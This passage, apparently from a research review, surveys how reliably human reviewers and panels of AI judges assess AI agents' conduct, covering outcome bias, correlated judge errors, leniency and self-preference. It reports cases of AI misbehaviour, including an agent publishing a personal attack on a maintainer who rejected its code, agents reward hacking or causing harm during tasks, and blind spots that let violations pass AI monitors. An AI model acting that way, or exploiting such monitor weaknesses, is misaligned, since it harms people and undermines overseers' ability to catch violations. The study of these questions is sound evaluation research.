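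AI judges struggle even more than the students to identify the kind of failure. Across the full benchmark, GPT-5.4 got 73.7% of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts right but identified the official failure type in only 13.5% of unsafe records. The best model at identifying failure types did so in 16.5%. The comparison is rough because the students saw only 50 records, but the gap is far too large to be due to sampling error.

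A panel could therefore unanimously find an agent at fault and still disagree about what it did wrong. That disagreement matters when the penalty depends on the kind of failure, or when the agent's owner wants to know what to fix.

### Judging what the agent understood

Reviewers sometimes have to decide whether an agent knew that it was doing something risky. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) compared this question with questions about the action itself. They cut off records just before a risky decision and had a model write its next thought and action. Three people labelled each of the 243 items. The sample deliberately included items on which AI judges had split, so it was probably harder than average.

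The table gives the results. Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works for any number of judges. The last column shows how often the most common answer from five AI judges matched the humans' label.

| Question | Human agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | AI panel matches humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the action safe? | 88.9% | 0.759 | 78.6% |
| What kind of response was it? | 78.4% | 0.729 | 81.6% |
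| How far did the reasoning recognise the risk? | 63.8% | 0.512 | 68.2% |

The last question had four possible answers: the agent's reasoning ignored the risk, mentioned it as a plain fact, treated it as a concern, or spelled out what might go wrong. The second and third answers are hard to tell apart, and reviewers can judge only from the agent's words.

The reasoning a model writes before it answers can mislead people who judge the model. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested seven computer science graduate students who work with language models. The students read a harmful request, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, and the model's reasoning about it. They then predicted whether the model's answer would be safe, which usually meant a refusal. One group could study 100 solved examples first, and the other had only the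 instructions.

There was no sign that studying the examples helped. The group that had them was right 76% of the time on 60 test cases, and the group without them 78%. Up to 75% of the answers in the researchers' data were unsafe, so someone who always predicted "unsafe" might have done almost as well. Agreement within the groups, measured by multi-rater kappa, was 0.290 with examples and 0.502 without. With only seven people, the differences between the groups may be noise.

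The participants' explanations suggest why. Some relied on the length of the reasoning or on words such as "illegal", then noticed that neither reliably predicted the outcome. A model could write that a request was illegal and that it should refuse, then answer it anyway. One participant spent more than an hour on the examples without finding a strategy. A simple statistical classifier beat both groups after training on the same 100 examples, using the model's internal activations instead of its text.

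Reviewers of a finished record have an easier job because they can see what the agent did next. But the study gives reason for caution about any verdict that depends on intent. An agent that wrote "I should not do this" before editing a protected file looks guiltier than one that edited it without comment, even though the written thought may have had little to do with the edit.

### When an AI judge reads the same records

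Several of these studies also compared the humans with an AI judge. In Chen and colleagues' audit, the two human annotators agreed with each other on 210 records, and the model DeepSeek-R1 gave the same label as they did on 202 of those (96%). The model had the same written criteria as the annotators, which made the task easy for it too.

In Jia and colleagues' study, the student pairs agreed on 128 records, and GPT-5.4 matched them on 109 of those, or 85%. This figure makes the AI judge look better because it leaves out the disputed records, which were presumably the hard ones. GPT-5.4 matched 78.1% of all individual labels, including those from split pairs, while the students matched each other on 80.0% of records. The AI judge therefore agreed with a student about as often as another student did. That is a modest standard, since both students disagreed with the AI judge on 19 records.

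Shang and colleagues' results are less favourable to AI judges. The humans agreed with each other 88.9% of the time on whether an action was safe, while the AI panel's answer matched theirs only 78.6% of the time. When all five AI judges gave the same answer, the match rate rose to 97.4%. The panel's errors were concentrated in cases where its members disagreed, so a platform could send those cases to humans.

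Humans can also set a higher bar than an AI judge for what counts as a violation. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, looked for harm that computer-using agents cause during ordinary tasks. In their main example, a user wants an account with limited access, and the agent turns on password logins for the whole system. An AI evaluator checked runs for harm, and three researchers reviewed samples of its verdicts by majority vote. They upheld 79.5% of the sampled findings of harm and 98% of the sampled findings of no harm.

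Jones and colleagues sampled cases by the evaluator's verdict, so these figures measure how often its positive and negative verdicts were right. They call the figures true positive and true negative rates, but those terms normally refer to sensitivity and specificity, which the figures don't measure.

The researchers rejected more of the evaluator's findings in some of the most serious scenarios. On one set of tasks, the evaluator found harm by Claude 4.5 Opus in 93.3% of scenarios, and the researchers confirmed it in 56.7%. They confirmed a finding only if the evaluator was right about what happened, whether it was harmful, what the user had wanted, and what the agent's reasoning showed. Ordinary mistakes, such as clicking "Delete" when the agent meant to click "Save", did not count. Like a single vote on a charge with several parts, this demanding standard favors the accused agent by reducing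 the number of confirmed findings.

Some published agreement figures are too generous to be useful. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports that human and automatic scores agreed in 91.0% of comparisons of helpfulness and 96.7% of comparisons of risk. The scores ran from 0 to 3, and two scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point. But the pass mark was 2, so a failing score of 1 from a human and a passing score of 2 from an automatic judge counted as agreement. Two judges picking scores at random would agree 62.5% of the time by this measure.

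### Who sits in a lay crowd

The reviewers in these studies had guidelines, and many had similar training. People recruited online may have little in common, so a crowd's verdict can depend on who joins. The best-known evidence of this is a few years old and concerns chatbots and online comments.

For the *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues asked people to rate the safety of conversations between humans and a chatbot. In one part of the study, 123 people from the United States, recruited for a balance of gender, age and ethnicity, each rated the same 350 conversations. Most safety datasets have only a few ratings per item and keep the majority answer. With more than a hundred ratings per conversation, researchers can see who disagrees. If 30% of raters call a conversation unsafe, for example, researchers can check whether those raters are spread across the whole crowd or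 include nearly everyone in one group that the others outvote.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how individual people would rate the toxicity of an online comment. A moderator could then choose the make-up of a jury, such as how many women or members of a minority it included, and the model would predict that jury's verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, the results differed from the standard classifier's on 14% of comments. The jurors were simulated, so this figure depends on how well the model predicted real people's ratings.

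Majority voting can turn a moderate difference between groups into nearly opposite verdicts. Suppose 60% of one group and 30% of another think a certain kind of agent conduct is wrong. A jury of nine drawn from the first group would convict 73% of the time, and one drawn from the second would convict 10% of the time. With 25 jurors, the figures would be 85% and 2%. A mixed jury of five from the first group and four from the second would convict about 40% of the time, and replacing a juror from one group with a juror from the other would change that rate.

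A crowd's composition should matter less when jurors are asked what an agent did than when they are asked whether it acted well. Whether the agent deleted a test file does not depend on a juror's age or nationality, although a juror's job may affect their ability to read the log. Opinions on whether a blunt message was abusive, or whether an agent should have asked before spending $40, may differ more between crowds. A larger crowd gives a steadier estimate of what that crowd thinks, but another crowd may think differently. Reporting the verdict without describing who was in the crowd therefore leaves out important information.

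### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People also judge a decision differently once they know its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including all the information the decision-maker had. The students rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the outcome was good. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but were still influenced by them.

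Hindsight has a related effect, making an accident seem more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people about a city's precautions against a flood. Of those deciding in advance, 24% thought the risk justified the precaution. Of those told that the city had gone without it and then flooded, 57% found the city negligent. Giving a third group instructions meant to counter hindsight made no significant difference.

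If people react similarly to AI agents, panels in disputes would lean towards finding the agent at fault, because complaints usually follow bad results. For example, two agents might each delete a folder because it looks unused. One folder is unused, and nobody complains. The other contains the only copy of a client's accounts, and its owner demands a refund. Both agents made the same choice on the same information, but only the second faces a panel, which knows the accounts were lost.

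Outcomes can also make an agent look better than it is. Tang and colleagues found that the phone agent AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action in 90.5% of risky situations, but it made a safe choice in only 19.0% of them. In 71.5%, it did nothing useful, for example because it tapped the wrong part of the screen. A judge who looked only for damage would clear the agent nine times out of ten, and might be surprised when a more capable version started doing harm.

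Withholding the outcome from reviewers might reduce outcome bias. Shang and colleagues' annotators judged an action at the point where the agent chose it, and Tang and colleagues' reviewers saw the screen and the proposed action without its later consequences. Neither study set out to test whether this reduces the bias, but a platform could do something similar by asking jurors to judge the decision first and showing them the damage only when they set the compensation. This seems more promising than telling jurors to ignore the outcome, since the warning in the flood experiment achieved little.

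This would not work for every charge. If the rule forbids a result, such as exposing customer data, the jurors have to know whether it happened. Some consequences are also evidence of what the agent did. If the log is incomplete, a missing file may be the only sign that the agent deleted it.

### The same error by a person and a machine

Jurors may hold an agent to a different standard from a human who did the same thing. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo and colleagues compared Americans' reactions to matching stories about people and machines and concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If that carries over to language-model agents, outcome bias could be stronger against an agent than against a human contractor, and showing that the agent meant well would help its owner less.

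In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues told participants about crashes in which a car controlled jointly by a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less.

Many disputes over agents look like the second kind. For example, an agent proposes a risky command, the user approves it without reading it, and the command deletes a database. The car experiments suggest that a lay jury might blame the user too much. But those participants were reading short stories about cars, and a user who has lost a database is more sympathetic than a careless driver. Asking jurors separately about the agent's error and the user's approval would at least show where they put the blame.

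### A crowd that chose itself

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission under a policy that requires a human who understands the code to be involved. The agent responded with a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and attributed the rejection to ego and fear of competition. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), and thousands of strangers began to argue about it online.

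Commenters were divided even though no one disputed that the agent's account had published the post. In a follow-up, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. Commenters tended to do so when they had followed a link straight to the agent's post, and less when they had read Shambaugh's version of events or the full discussion of the code. The estimate is one person's impression, he had an obvious stake in the matter, and commenters are not a random sample of readers.

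If the estimate is roughly right, a jury of nine drawn at random from all the commenters would have sided with the agent about 5% of the time. A jury drawn from a single forum that linked only to the agent's post might well have sided with the agent much more often, because its members would have voted on a different record. In the studies above, all reviewers of a given case read the same material, and a platform can arrange this for its jurors too. A comment section can't ensure this, so counting its comments as votes mixes disagreement about the conduct with differences in what people have read.

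The commenters were also answering different questions. Some cared about whether the project should accept code from AI agents, others about whether the post was abusive, and others about whether an agent can be at fault at all. A person could think the policy unfair and the post indefensible, but a count of who "sided with the agent" can't capture that view. Commenters judging fault also lacked an important piece of evidence, the operator's account. The agent's operator, who remained anonymous, contacted Shambaugh only later and denied ordering the attack or reviewing the post before it appeared.

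## Why panels of AI judges make the same mistakes

A panel of AI judges is much less reliable than its size suggests, because models make many of the same mistakes, even when they come from competing companies. A platform can pick models from different companies in the hope that the majority will outvote each model's mistakes, but this fails when most of the judges make the same mistake. The panel does avoid two problems of a comment section, because the platform can give every judge the same record and the same question.

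### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, published in May 2026, gives the most detailed measurement. Its panel had nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, a task called natural language inference. For example, "The shop closed at noon" contradicts "The shop was open all evening". A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

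Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of pairs. If their errors were independent, two typical judges would both be wrong on about 11% of pairs. The average correlation between their errors, φ, was 0.391, which raises that figure to about 19%. By the Kish formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

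Kohli also simulated a panel of independent judges. For each real judge, Kohli calculated how often it gave each possible answer for each correct answer, separately for pairs that people found easy, medium and hard. The simulation then independently drew nine votes per pair at those rates, and repeated this 10,000 times.

| | Simulated independent panel | Real panel |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | about 94% | 72.0% |
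| Unanimous verdict is right | almost 100% | 90.9% |
| Pairs on which all nine judges are wrong | fewer than 1 | 51 |

The real panel of nine judges was unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of them. Unanimity was still a useful sign, since the panel was right on 90.9% of these pairs but only 63.1% of the pairs that split it. However, if the nine judges had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost certainly have been right.

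Judges unavoidably share some mistakes because some pairs are hard for everyone. Kohli's simulation allowed for this with three levels of difficulty, which explained only 6.8% of the 22-point shortfall, while ten levels explained 13.5%. But these levels reflect what people find hard, so pairs that only language models find hard would still count as unexplained.

The judges also shared a bias toward seeing contradictions. In 26 of the 51 cases that all nine got wrong, the main error was to see a contradiction where people saw none, although only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictions. Judges of agent conduct could share a similar bias, such as treating any edit to a test file as cheating, and a larger panel would not correct it.

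The effective number of votes hardly changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the answers or made the models' output more random. Asking the judges to reason in writing before answering raised φ to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

### The best judge and the average judge

Kohli repeated the test on three other tasks. In all four, the best single judge matched or beat the panel:

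| Task | Panel | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Language inference, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better AI answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first set, removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o.

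Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one. A method based on the correlations closed 21% of it on one task but did worse than a plain majority vote on another. At least one judge was right on 94.9% of the pairs in the first set, but the weighting methods could not identify which judge to trust on each pair.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 models, treats the share of questions that every model gets wrong as a limit on how accurate any combination of them can be. On a mathematics test, 17 models all failed the same 5.2% of problems. On a set of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models answered each question correctly. The paper also proves that this share cannot be worked out from correlations between pairs of models. However, the limit is of little use for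 predicting how well a panel will choose between guilty and not guilty, because whenever the judges disagree, at least one of them is right.

Kohli's results seem to contradict an early argument for AI panels. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. The judges checked whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa.

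| Question set | GPT-4 | Average panel member | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.736 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.840 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets at less than a seventh of the cost. But GPT-4 was a weak baseline, partly because of its prompt. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel did slightly better than its own best member on two sets and slightly worse on the third.

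The two studies are compatible because they emphasise different comparisons. Verga and colleagues' panel and Kohli's both clearly beat their average member, Kohli's by 72.0% to about 67.5% on the first set. A majority vote cancels some of the errors that only one or two judges make. But when the judges share most of their errors, the vote cancels few of them, and weaker judges can outvote the best one.

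A platform needs cases with known answers to find its best judge, and the best judge on one task may not be the best on another. In Kohli's study, the best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. If a platform has no cases with known answers, a panel is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a poor judge.

### Measurements on agents' conduct

None of Kohli's tasks involved an agent's conduct. Some of the "correct" answers were debatable, and 36 of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity was not the main problem, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but that would not make their remaining mistakes independent.

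In the closest equivalent for conduct, Shang and colleagues tested whether five AI judges could tell if an agent's action was safe. The panel matched the human labels on 66 of 84 actions (78.6%), only one more than the best judge alone. Individual judges ranged from 71% to 77%. Five equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would have reached about 89%. As in Kohli's study, the panel beat the average judge, roughly tied with the best and fell well short of the accuracy expected from independent judges.

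When the five judges disagreed, the majority was right on only 29 of 46 actions. The panel might do better on a sample with fewer split cases. But its judges also had a written explanation of the risk in each scenario, and a panel hearing a real dispute might not have that help.

Judges can also agree on a wrong verdict about reward hacking. For *BAITBENCH*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs. Human annotators then reviewed a small set of mostly difficult runs. The two models agreed on 23 of these, but the humans disagreed with both models on five of those 23. The sample is far too small and selective to give an overall error rate, but it shows that agreement between two judges can be weak evidence in a hard case.

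In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), AI judges unanimously flagged 3.5% of benign records as hacks. This would be a serious problem where hacks are rare, though the paper presents it as a sign of consistency. Among 1,000 runs with 20 real hacks, the judges would unanimously flag about 34 benign runs. Even if they also unanimously flagged all 20 hacks, only 37% of their unanimous flags would be correct. If three judges made errors independently, each would have to flag about a third of benign runs to produce that many unanimous false flags.

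AI judges can also share a bias towards leniency. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three AI judges assess code from eight versions of a coding agent on 250 software problems, then compared their verdicts with test results. The judges accepted a larger share of failed solutions from more capable versions, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and that share. A capable agent's failed code probably looks more like working code. If the same holds for false claims of success, a panel would miss more of them from the agents people trust most.

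Long records also seem to be a common weakness. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested how well AI judges detect reward hacking in records from several sources. The four strongest judges were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two sources with long records of tool use. They may not have failed on the same records, but a panel of them would still be weakest on long records of tool use, which disputes over agents often involve.

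### Shared developers and rising ability

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It compares pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, using answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the larger leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the smaller one, the figures were 60% and 33%.

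Two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they shared a developer or an architecture. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised this agreement by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these shared features. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than an average pair, while a shared developer added only 2.2 points.

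Picking the most capable model from each company may therefore not produce a varied panel. But part of the effect could come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same error, and this will happen more often with accurate models.

Kim and colleagues' measure also doesn't apply directly to verdicts of guilty or not guilty. Each case has only one wrong answer, so two judges who are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure is φ, which measures how often they are wrong about the same cases.

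A judge can also make the same mistakes as the agent it judges. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models' work. The grading model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, which inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same developer. Similarly, an agent might misread an instruction, and a panel of models that misread it the same way would judge the agent's conduct correct.

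Nobody has established exactly why models from different companies make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that the causes are overlapping training data from the public internet, similar training on human feedback, and similar architectures. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. These correlations probably overstate the problem for judges of past conduct, because when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they reason independently.

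### Whether mixing model families helps

Mixing model families usually lowers the correlation between judges' errors, though the size of the drop varies widely. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the correlation was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families. Its 21 judges, some of which differed only in their prompts, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding one with a new prompt. Unlike Kohli's panel, this one outperformed every individual judge.

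Kohli found a much smaller difference, with correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.603. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard pairs.

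Two models with a lower correlation can still share almost as many mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims. They inferred each model's judgement from its internal activations as well as from its written answers. With one method of reading the activations, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they did not. With another method, the figures were 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed pairs.

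The reason is that shared mistakes also depend on how often each judge is wrong. Suppose two judges miss shares m₁ and m₂ of real violations, and φ is the correlation between their misses. Then:

share of violations that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + φ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

If two judges each miss 25% of violations and the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.36, both will miss the same 13.0% of violations. If choosing one judge from another family lowers φ to 0.26, this falls to 11.1%. Replacing one judge with one that misses only 20%, with φ still at 0.36, reduces it almost as much, to 11.2%. A less accurate judge from a new family could therefore easily cancel out the gain from mixing families.

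Shang and colleagues have weak evidence for attributing some of their panels' quality to mixing vendors. Across their three questions about agents' behaviour, a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 74.7% of the cases it decided. Replacing Gemini with a second OpenAI model, GPT-4o, lowered this to 74.4%. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o instead kept the same mix of vendors but made a larger difference, raising accuracy to 78.4%.

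A much larger panel may add little. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 judges were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes on language tasks like Kohli's. A different panel of 32 was worth 1.68 votes when judging whether online comments were toxic, which is closer to judging conduct because it asks whether something broke a social norm.

Choosing judges for how well they complement each other worked somewhat better. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with models that ranked much lower individually. On all four tasks, some of these swaps made the panel more varied and more accurate, but the swaps they chose for variety raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They selected and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

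Two models can have opposite biases and still share the errors that matter most. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods for judging whether phone agents had completed their tasks. They ran each method on 931 records, once with GPT-5-mini and once with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. With GPT-5-mini, at least four of the five methods misjudged the same 48 records, mostly successful runs that they rejected. With Qwen, at least four misjudged the same 78, nearly all failed runs that they accepted.

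The two lists shared 22 records, while chance alone would have produced about four. Most of the shared records were wrong approvals, since Qwen accepted 17 of the 18 failed runs that GPT-5-mini wrongly accepted. Adding Qwen to a GPT-5-mini panel could therefore have corrected many unfair rejections but almost none of these wrong approvals.

### Adding people or rule-based checks

A panel of language models may gain more from adding a different kind of judge, such as a person, than from adding another model. Kohli estimated that ten people's labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models provided. Kohli drew the labels at random from the hundred available for each item, treating the people as interchangeable. Reviewers who share a workplace and training may be less independent than the people in this estimate.

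Ordinary software can also catch violations that a language model misses. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), an AI judge read full transcripts of agents at work, including every tool call, but missed 12 of the 27 safety violations found by a grading system that checked the calls' content against fixed rules. The judge had the source code containing those rules, but it did not apply them reliably and sometimes justified the agent's violations. When given the complete audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

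This comparison favours software, because it covers only violations that the grading system had caught. Software that applies fixed rules cannot determine whether an agent should have asked before acting. But if agents are forbidden to delete files in a certain folder, a program can search the log for deletions there, and it is unlikely to make the same mistakes as a language model. The panel then only has to judge whether the deletion was justified.

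## Leniency, favouritism and persuasion in single AI judges

The mistakes that AI judges share often lean in one direction. Many judges accept bad work too readily, favour answers from their own model family, or believe an agent's account of what it did without checking it. If every judge on a panel has the same bias, a majority vote can't cancel it and may strengthen it.

### Judges that approve almost everything

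Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured leniency on a teaching task. They had each of 14 language models write feedback on the mistakes in 366 Python programs by high-school students. All 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid, for example because it suggested a wrong fix or described code that wasn't in the program.

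Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. If invalid feedback is treated as a violation, their specificity was above 96% and their sensitivity below 25%. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be correct about 91% of the time on this material, slightly less often than one that approved everything.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least lenient. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. Because so little feedback is invalid, about four in five of its rejections would be wrong.

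A simple majority of the 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Condorcet's theorem predicts this kind of failure when judges are this lenient. About 9.7% of the judges' answers were also missing or garbled. Because the majority rule accepted feedback only if at least eight judges called it valid, each unusable answer had the same effect as a vote to reject.

Jain and colleagues' alternative, the *minority veto*, rejects feedback when at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. Missing answers don't count under this rule. It rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

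The improvement was limited because the judges shared many of their mistakes. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so no voting threshold could have caught it. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

### Correcting the total but not the verdict

Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. The table shows each method's largest error in that estimate.

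| Method | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Simple majority | 14.8 |
| Simple majority, after repairing garbled answers | 4.8 |
| Minority veto, after the same repairs | 2.8 |
| Correction fitted on five human-labelled sets | 1.2 |

These estimates of the valid share are more accurate than the individual verdicts behind them, because wrong rejections and wrong acceptances partly cancel out. When 7.5% of feedback is invalid, the minority veto wrongly rejects about 4% of all feedback and wrongly accepts about 5%. About 9% of its verdicts are therefore wrong, but its estimate of the valid share is off by only one percentage point.

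The correction in the last row treats each judge's bias as something to measure and subtract. For one model's feedback and one judge:

share judged valid = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − r)

Here g is the true share of valid feedback, a is the share of valid feedback that the judge accepts, and r is the share of invalid feedback that it rejects. With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 such equations and 42 unknowns. A computer searches for the values that fit best.

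Without human labels, the search tends to reproduce the judges' own bias, with errors of up to 15.8 points. Jain and colleagues therefore penalised solutions that departed from the available human labels. Labelling one model's feedback was enough to match the minority veto, and labelling five models' feedback reduced the error to 1.2 points on the remaining model. Each set contained roughly 900 to 1,200 pieces of feedback, so five sets required about 5,000 human labels.

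For a single judge with known error rates, Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a simpler formula. Applied to violations, it becomes:

true share of violations = (share convicted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 25% sensitivity and 96% specificity convicts 5% of runs. The formula gives a true violation rate of 4.8%. If the judge's specificity is really 95%, the estimate falls to zero, because false convictions would account for the entire 5%. Correcting for the errors of a judge this weak requires measuring its specificity very precisely, which takes many innocent cases with reliable labels.

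Neither correction identifies which runs were violations, so a platform could learn that its judge misses three violations in four and still not know which cleared agents were guilty. Jain and colleagues also assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it assesses. Li's *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* gives reason to doubt this, because its judges accepted more failed code from more capable agents.

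### When the judge is too harsh

A low threshold for conviction would work very badly with the AI judge in *PROBE* (2026), which checked whether agents had followed written policies. Human annotators agreed on 207 cases and found violations in 20% of them, while the judge found violations in 77%. The judge missed only 4 of the 42 violations but wrongly convicted the agent in 121 of the other 165 cases, so about three-quarters of its convictions were false.

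AI judges of mathematics are more often lenient than strict, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic checking. One judge in the review accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, but another, the specialised model AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A platform choosing a voting threshold therefore can't assume that its judge is lenient.

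### Favouritism or better work

A model that ranks its own answers first may be biased, or its answers may be the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated the two explanations by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers for each question without being told which model wrote which. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

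On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher out of eight than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight favoured their own answers, by amounts ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 did so 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers best, and its bias was only 0.97 places. Qwen 3.8 27B did so 18.8% of the time and still favoured its own answers slightly.

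Removing the scoring criteria left the bias at about the same size, and revealing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 places. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients. Ansari and colleagues did not have a completed review by doctors, so their results show that judges differ on their own answers but don't show who is right.

A judge that favours its own work in rankings can still give it low scores. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. It was a strict marker in general. If a platform convicted agents whose scores fell below a fixed mark, Terra could be harder on its own work than the other judges would be.

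The same approach works for whole model families. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families choose between pairs of answers that the judge itself had not written. How much more often a judge picked its own family's answers than other families' depended almost entirely on quality, with a correlation of 0.95 with how good each family's answers were. This difference is an obvious measure of bias, and it made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look neutral.

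Awuni and colleagues compared how often different judges supported answers from the same model family. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 62.0% of the time, while the other judges did so 54.4% of the time. Yi's answers were weaker, with figures of 49.7% and 42.1%, but the gap was the same 7.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Adjusting for human judgements of quality did not reduce the effect.

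Familiarity probably explains much of judges' favouritism towards models from their own family. Judges could predict these models' text more easily, word by word, and adjusting for this shrank the favouritism by 61%. A judge can therefore favour a related model without recognising it, so hiding the author's name won't help much.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference when writing style was removed. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then scored one another's selections. Once the researchers had controlled for selection quality and judge strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores, models no longer scored their own selections higher. This fits the familiarity explanation, because a selection from a fixed list has no prose style to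 recognise.

In that experiment, judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed the selection to another language model, whether or not the label was true. Ansari and colleagues used real model names, which may explain why they saw no such increase.

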